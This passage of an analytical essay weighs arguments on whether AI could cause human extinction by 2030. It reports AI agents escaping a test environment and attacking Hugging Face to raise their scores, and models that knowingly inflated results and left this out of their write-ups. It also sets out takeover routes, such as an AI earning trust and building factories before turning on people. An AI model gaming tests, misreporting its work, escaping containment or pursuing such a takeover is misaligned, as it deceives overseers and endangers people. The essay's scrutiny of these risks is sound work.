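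Company leaders sound more confident. Amodei, for example, thinks powerful AI will almost certainly arrive by 2030. But even if he is right, powerful AI as he defines it may be much less capable than the AI Hubinger fears, in which case the research loop would have to continue after it arrived to reach that level.

### Would a superintelligence want the wrong things?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the most pessimistic answer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin by arguing that developers train a model until it behaves well enough but don't choose the motives it ends up with, and that many different motives can produce the same good behaviour in training.

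Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, which gave us a taste for sweet food and sex. Those tastes worked well for a very long time, until people invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. A superintelligence would similarly have far more options than it had in training, and might use them to get something its makers did not intend.

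Power would help a superintelligence achieve almost any goal, so it might take control from humans without hating them. Developers would struggle to learn by trial and error, because tests on weaker systems may not show how a superintelligence would behave, and humanity might not recover from the first serious failure.

Yudkowsky has thought the situation hopeless for years. In an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard." Kraus (2025) quotes the post in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book.

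The incidents of summer 2026 are the best real-world evidence for the pessimists, especially the one in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The models acted as if they wanted a high score, and breaking into another company was a way to get one, so the attack didn't require a desire for power. This is a small-scale version of the pattern Yudkowsky and Soares predict. But the attack isn't evidence that an AI would want to kill anyone, or would pursue a goal for years rather than for the length of a test. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind doubts that current systems tend to develop such long-term goals.

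Newport thinks the incidents are weak evidence about AI in general. An AI agent, he explains, is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out and records the result. Millions of programmers use such agents without alarm. The agents in the summer attacks were unusual because people had given them hacking tools, a model whose developers had removed its usual refusals, few limits on what they could do, and a long time to keep trying unsupervised.

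He also cites a scan in which OpenAI looked at "tens of millions" of coding-agent records and found no high-severity incidents. This is a strong result for ordinary agents. If the scan covered 30 million independent records and would have caught anything serious, OpenAI could be about 95% confident that the true rate of such incidents is below one in ten million records. But the scan provides little evidence about the unusual agents that Newport fears, and it would miss an agent that was good at hiding what it did.

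Newport thinks the companies should stop building these particular agents, and that doing so would cost them essentially no revenue. This is a good argument that disaster isn't inevitable, but it is less reassuring about what will happen, because he also says that companies like Anthropic are rushing to give such agents more powerful tools and more freedom.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In his view, humans have both only because we evolved by competing with one another, and a machine that people design needn't have that drive.

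That is a good reply to anyone who thinks clever machines automatically become tyrants. It works less well against Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that an AI would seek control because control is useful for achieving other goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into somebody else's computers even though they hadn't evolved to dominate anyone.

Hubinger's position is more moderate than the book's. He thinks the risk from current models is low, but that nobody yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence. The two cases differ largely in how well people can supervise the AI. People can usually read a current model's work, catch many of its tricks and retrain it, but they would struggle to check the work of something far cleverer than they are.

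AI could do the checking instead, which is roughly the plan Samuel Marks described, but Epoch AI's experiment is discouraging for that plan. The transcripts show that both models recognised that repeating runs would falsely inflate their scores, and did it anyway. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye can't tell how far this was deliberate cheating rather than confusion, but a confused model wouldn't be much more useful for alignment research than a dishonest one.

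### Could it take control?

Today's AI systems couldn't cause human extinction. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that they can't make humanity lose control of AI, according to Axios. To do that, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down.

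Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would be far better at all of this. Their favourite comparison is with chess, where a beginner playing the best program can't predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win. In the same way, we can't list the steps a superintelligence would take, because if we could think of all the good ones we would be as clever as it is.

Hamiel dismisses this kind of argument. He says people who warn of extinction never give specifics, and that assuming a powerful AI will just "figure it out" is "magic, not technology." He advises readers to ask exactly how extinction would happen.

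He is right that a missing plan is a weakness. The chess comparison has another, because chess players begin with the same pieces. An ordinary player could beat the best program in the world if the program started with only a king and pawns. A new superintelligence would have no army, factories or hands, while humanity would have all three. The outcome depends on how large an advantage intelligence can overcome, and nobody has good evidence about that.

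Sebastian Benthall, who builds software for modelling complex societies, thinks AI researchers are the wrong people to ask. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), he describes humanity as "volatile, diverse, and resilient." To judge whether machines could dominate it, he would study how well past attempts at domination worked, including those that used technology. He would also look at where the machines get their electricity and parts, how easily people could sabotage that supply, and who would pay for it all.

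An AI in a data centre would have a serious supply problem, because it depends on people to run its power stations and cooling and to provide replacement chips. If it openly attacks people while it still depends on them, they can cut off these supplies.

A sensible AI wouldn't start an open conflict with people. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, there is hardly any human resistance, because the superintelligence waits until alignment appears to be solved. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and brings unprecedented stability. By the time it turns on people, it has its own factories. This strategy is a much better answer to Benthall than the chess comparison, since sabotage works only if people know they have an enemy. It also slows the AI down, because earning that much trust and building the factories both take time.

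Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think the pace of AI's effects depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. A power company might take years to let an AI run its equipment, however good the AI is. If they are right, a superintelligence that arrived in 2028 would control few important systems at first.

But an AI can get access without permission by breaking in, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Break-ins mostly provide access to computers, though, and the AI would still need a way to turn that into power over the physical world. Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their emphasis on resilience makes sense on almost any view of the danger, because if power companies can keep running through a cyberattack, it matters little whether the attacker was a criminal or a superintelligence.

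Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Many people probably would, but that doesn't show the essay is wrong. Similarly, Hamiel blames fear of AI on an appetite for dystopian films, which wouldn't show that the fear is wrong.

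An AI might also gain control without robots, by persuading people to act for it. Hamiel points out that people can easily manipulate AIs too, so defenders could use the same tactic. That is true of current models, but a superintelligence would presumably be harder to fool, and nobody can test that until one exists.

To illustrate the pessimistic view, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the apex intelligence should "go ask a chicken." But there are far more chickens than people, so the comparison more strongly supports the claim that a superintelligence could dominate us than the claim that it would wipe us out.

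### Would everyone die?

Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic research, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) explains that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where humans live. The few survivors would have to be unable to feed themselves or have children, and our attempts to understand and respond to the threat would have to fail.

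Even a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive. The worst cases that ÓhÉigeartaigh discusses fall a long way short of that:

| Catastrophe | Estimated death toll | Survivors if the same share of today's eight billion died |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza | 1% to 5% of the world | 7.6 to 7.9 billion |
| Epidemics among indigenous Americans after European contact | 90% of the population | 800 million |
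| Nuclear war between Russia and the United States (a model) | Over 5 billion people | Under 3 billion |

Most of the deaths in the nuclear model come from famine, because smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. Other modellers expect less smoke and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that a nuclear war probably wouldn't cause extinction directly, though it would badly damage the world's ability to cope with anything else.

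Engineered diseases are more worrying than natural ones. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work showing how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Experts disagree about how likely an engineered pandemic is to cause extinction. One pair of researchers rated the chance as "extremely low" without ruling it out, while the philosopher Toby Ord put it as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. Spread evenly over that period, Ord's figure comes to about 0.1% for the three years to the end of 2029. It covers all engineered pandemics, so the risk from AI would be only part of that 0.1%, unless AI has made such pandemics more likely than Ord assumed.

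These comparisons may make people look safer than they are, because none of the disasters was an attempt to kill everyone. A hostile superintelligence could combine several methods, watch how people responded and go after the survivors. In *AI 2027*, it uses biological weapons on cities, then sends drones after people in bunkers and submarines. Pinker's reaction to the scenario is "Really? Really?" That isn't an argument, but the scenario would require great competence from an AI that nobody has built.

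An AI could also kill everyone without trying to. The scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh links most directly to extinction begins with people losing control of an AI that can plan better than they can. It might then alter the Earth's environment on a huge scale for its own purposes, without regard for whether humans survived. People have driven many species extinct in much the same way, usually unintentionally. But that generally took much longer than three years, and an AI would need an enormous amount of machinery to do the same to humans.

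Benthall argues that talk of extinction by AI often misidentifies the danger. Risk analysts sometimes treat risk as a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is what does the damage, the exposure is what people could lose, and the vulnerability is how badly the hazard would affect it. If an AI helps someone make a deadly virus, Benthall says, the hazard is the virus. Whether a virus could kill everyone is a question about biology, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of it. If such a virus is possible, somebody may still make it without AI, somewhat later. He therefore finds it odd that the warnings have caused so much alarm about AI and so little about our underinvestment in public health.

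This is a fair criticism of estimates like Hubinger's 10%, which depend partly on biology, war and industry as well as on AI. But "somewhat later" matters, because if AI brings a dangerous virus forward by fifteen years, the world has fifteen fewer years to develop vaccines and better warning systems. Benthall's argument also doesn't cover an AI that acts for its own reasons, since such an AI could look for another weapon if better public health made viruses ineffective.

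RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Its researchers couldn't show in any of their scenarios that AI could "definitely create an extinction threat to humanity," but they couldn't rule it out. Hamiel quotes this as an example of how "nobody ever closes the door on destruction," and says that tiny probabilities then get exaggerated.

Hamiel is right that failing to rule something out isn't evidence for it. However, "definitely" is a very high standard for a threat from future technology. RAND's conclusion is consistent with a risk of one in a million or a risk of 5%, so it gives little support to either Hamiel or Coxon.

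Gary Marcus disputes the claim at this last step. In *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, Moriarty (2026) reports that Marcus calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd fantasies and thinks the constant focus on them has made it harder to deal with the harms AI is already causing. Marcus still expects AI to cause deaths, and he thinks the White House is wrong to let companies police themselves.

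A person can consistently expect AI to kill many people and reject the idea that it will kill everyone by 2030. But the two dangers share some causes. A rule that stopped companies from letting AI agents use hacking tools unsupervised would reduce the ordinary harms that worry Marcus and make a takeover harder, so he and Coxon could both support it while disagreeing about extinction.

### Which steps does the date strain most?

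The first and last steps, reaching superintelligence and then killing everyone, are the hardest to fit in by 2030. In December 2026, about 37 months remained until the end of 2029 and 49 until the end of 2030. The longer the research loop takes, the less time an AI would have to build factories, win people's trust or hunt down survivors.

*AI 2027* shows how little room this timeline leaves. It is one of the fastest detailed scenarios published, and in it humans die in mid-2030, about six months too late for a deadline of the end of 2029. If the breakthroughs came a year later and everything else took just as long, the deaths would come in mid-2031, after the end of 2030 too. Its authors' median estimates were later than the year they chose for the scenario.

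The first step requires AI research to accelerate, probably soon. Google DeepMind hadn't found a significant acceleration by October 2026, and the models in Epoch AI's experiment couldn't reproduce one good idea from human researchers. Both findings could be out of date within a year, and this step would then look much easier.

The last step looks harder to rush. A superintelligence could copy itself in minutes, but it would still have to mine metal, build machines and move them around, which takes longer. If it wanted to survive, it would need to replace the people who run its power stations and chip factories before it killed them. Perhaps it could design robots that build more robots very quickly, but it would have to start with the factories people had in 2028 or 2029.

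This delay wouldn't apply to an AI that didn't care about its own survival, or to a human group that used AI to make a biological weapon, because neither would have to replace anyone. The human group wouldn't need a superintelligence either. But both would be relying on a weapon to reach everyone on Earth, with no machines to kill any survivors, and research on extinction suggests this is the least likely part.

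Taking control comes somewhere in the middle. By 2030, AI would have fewer robots and important systems to take over than it would later, but people would also have had less time to prepare their defences.

The early date makes misalignment more likely. If companies build superintelligence by 2029, they will have had three years, spent racing each other, to solve a problem that Hubinger says they have no plan for. A deadline of 2040 would give an AI much more time to arrive and to build what it needed, but it would also give people eleven more years to make sure that the AI wouldn't try to hurt them.
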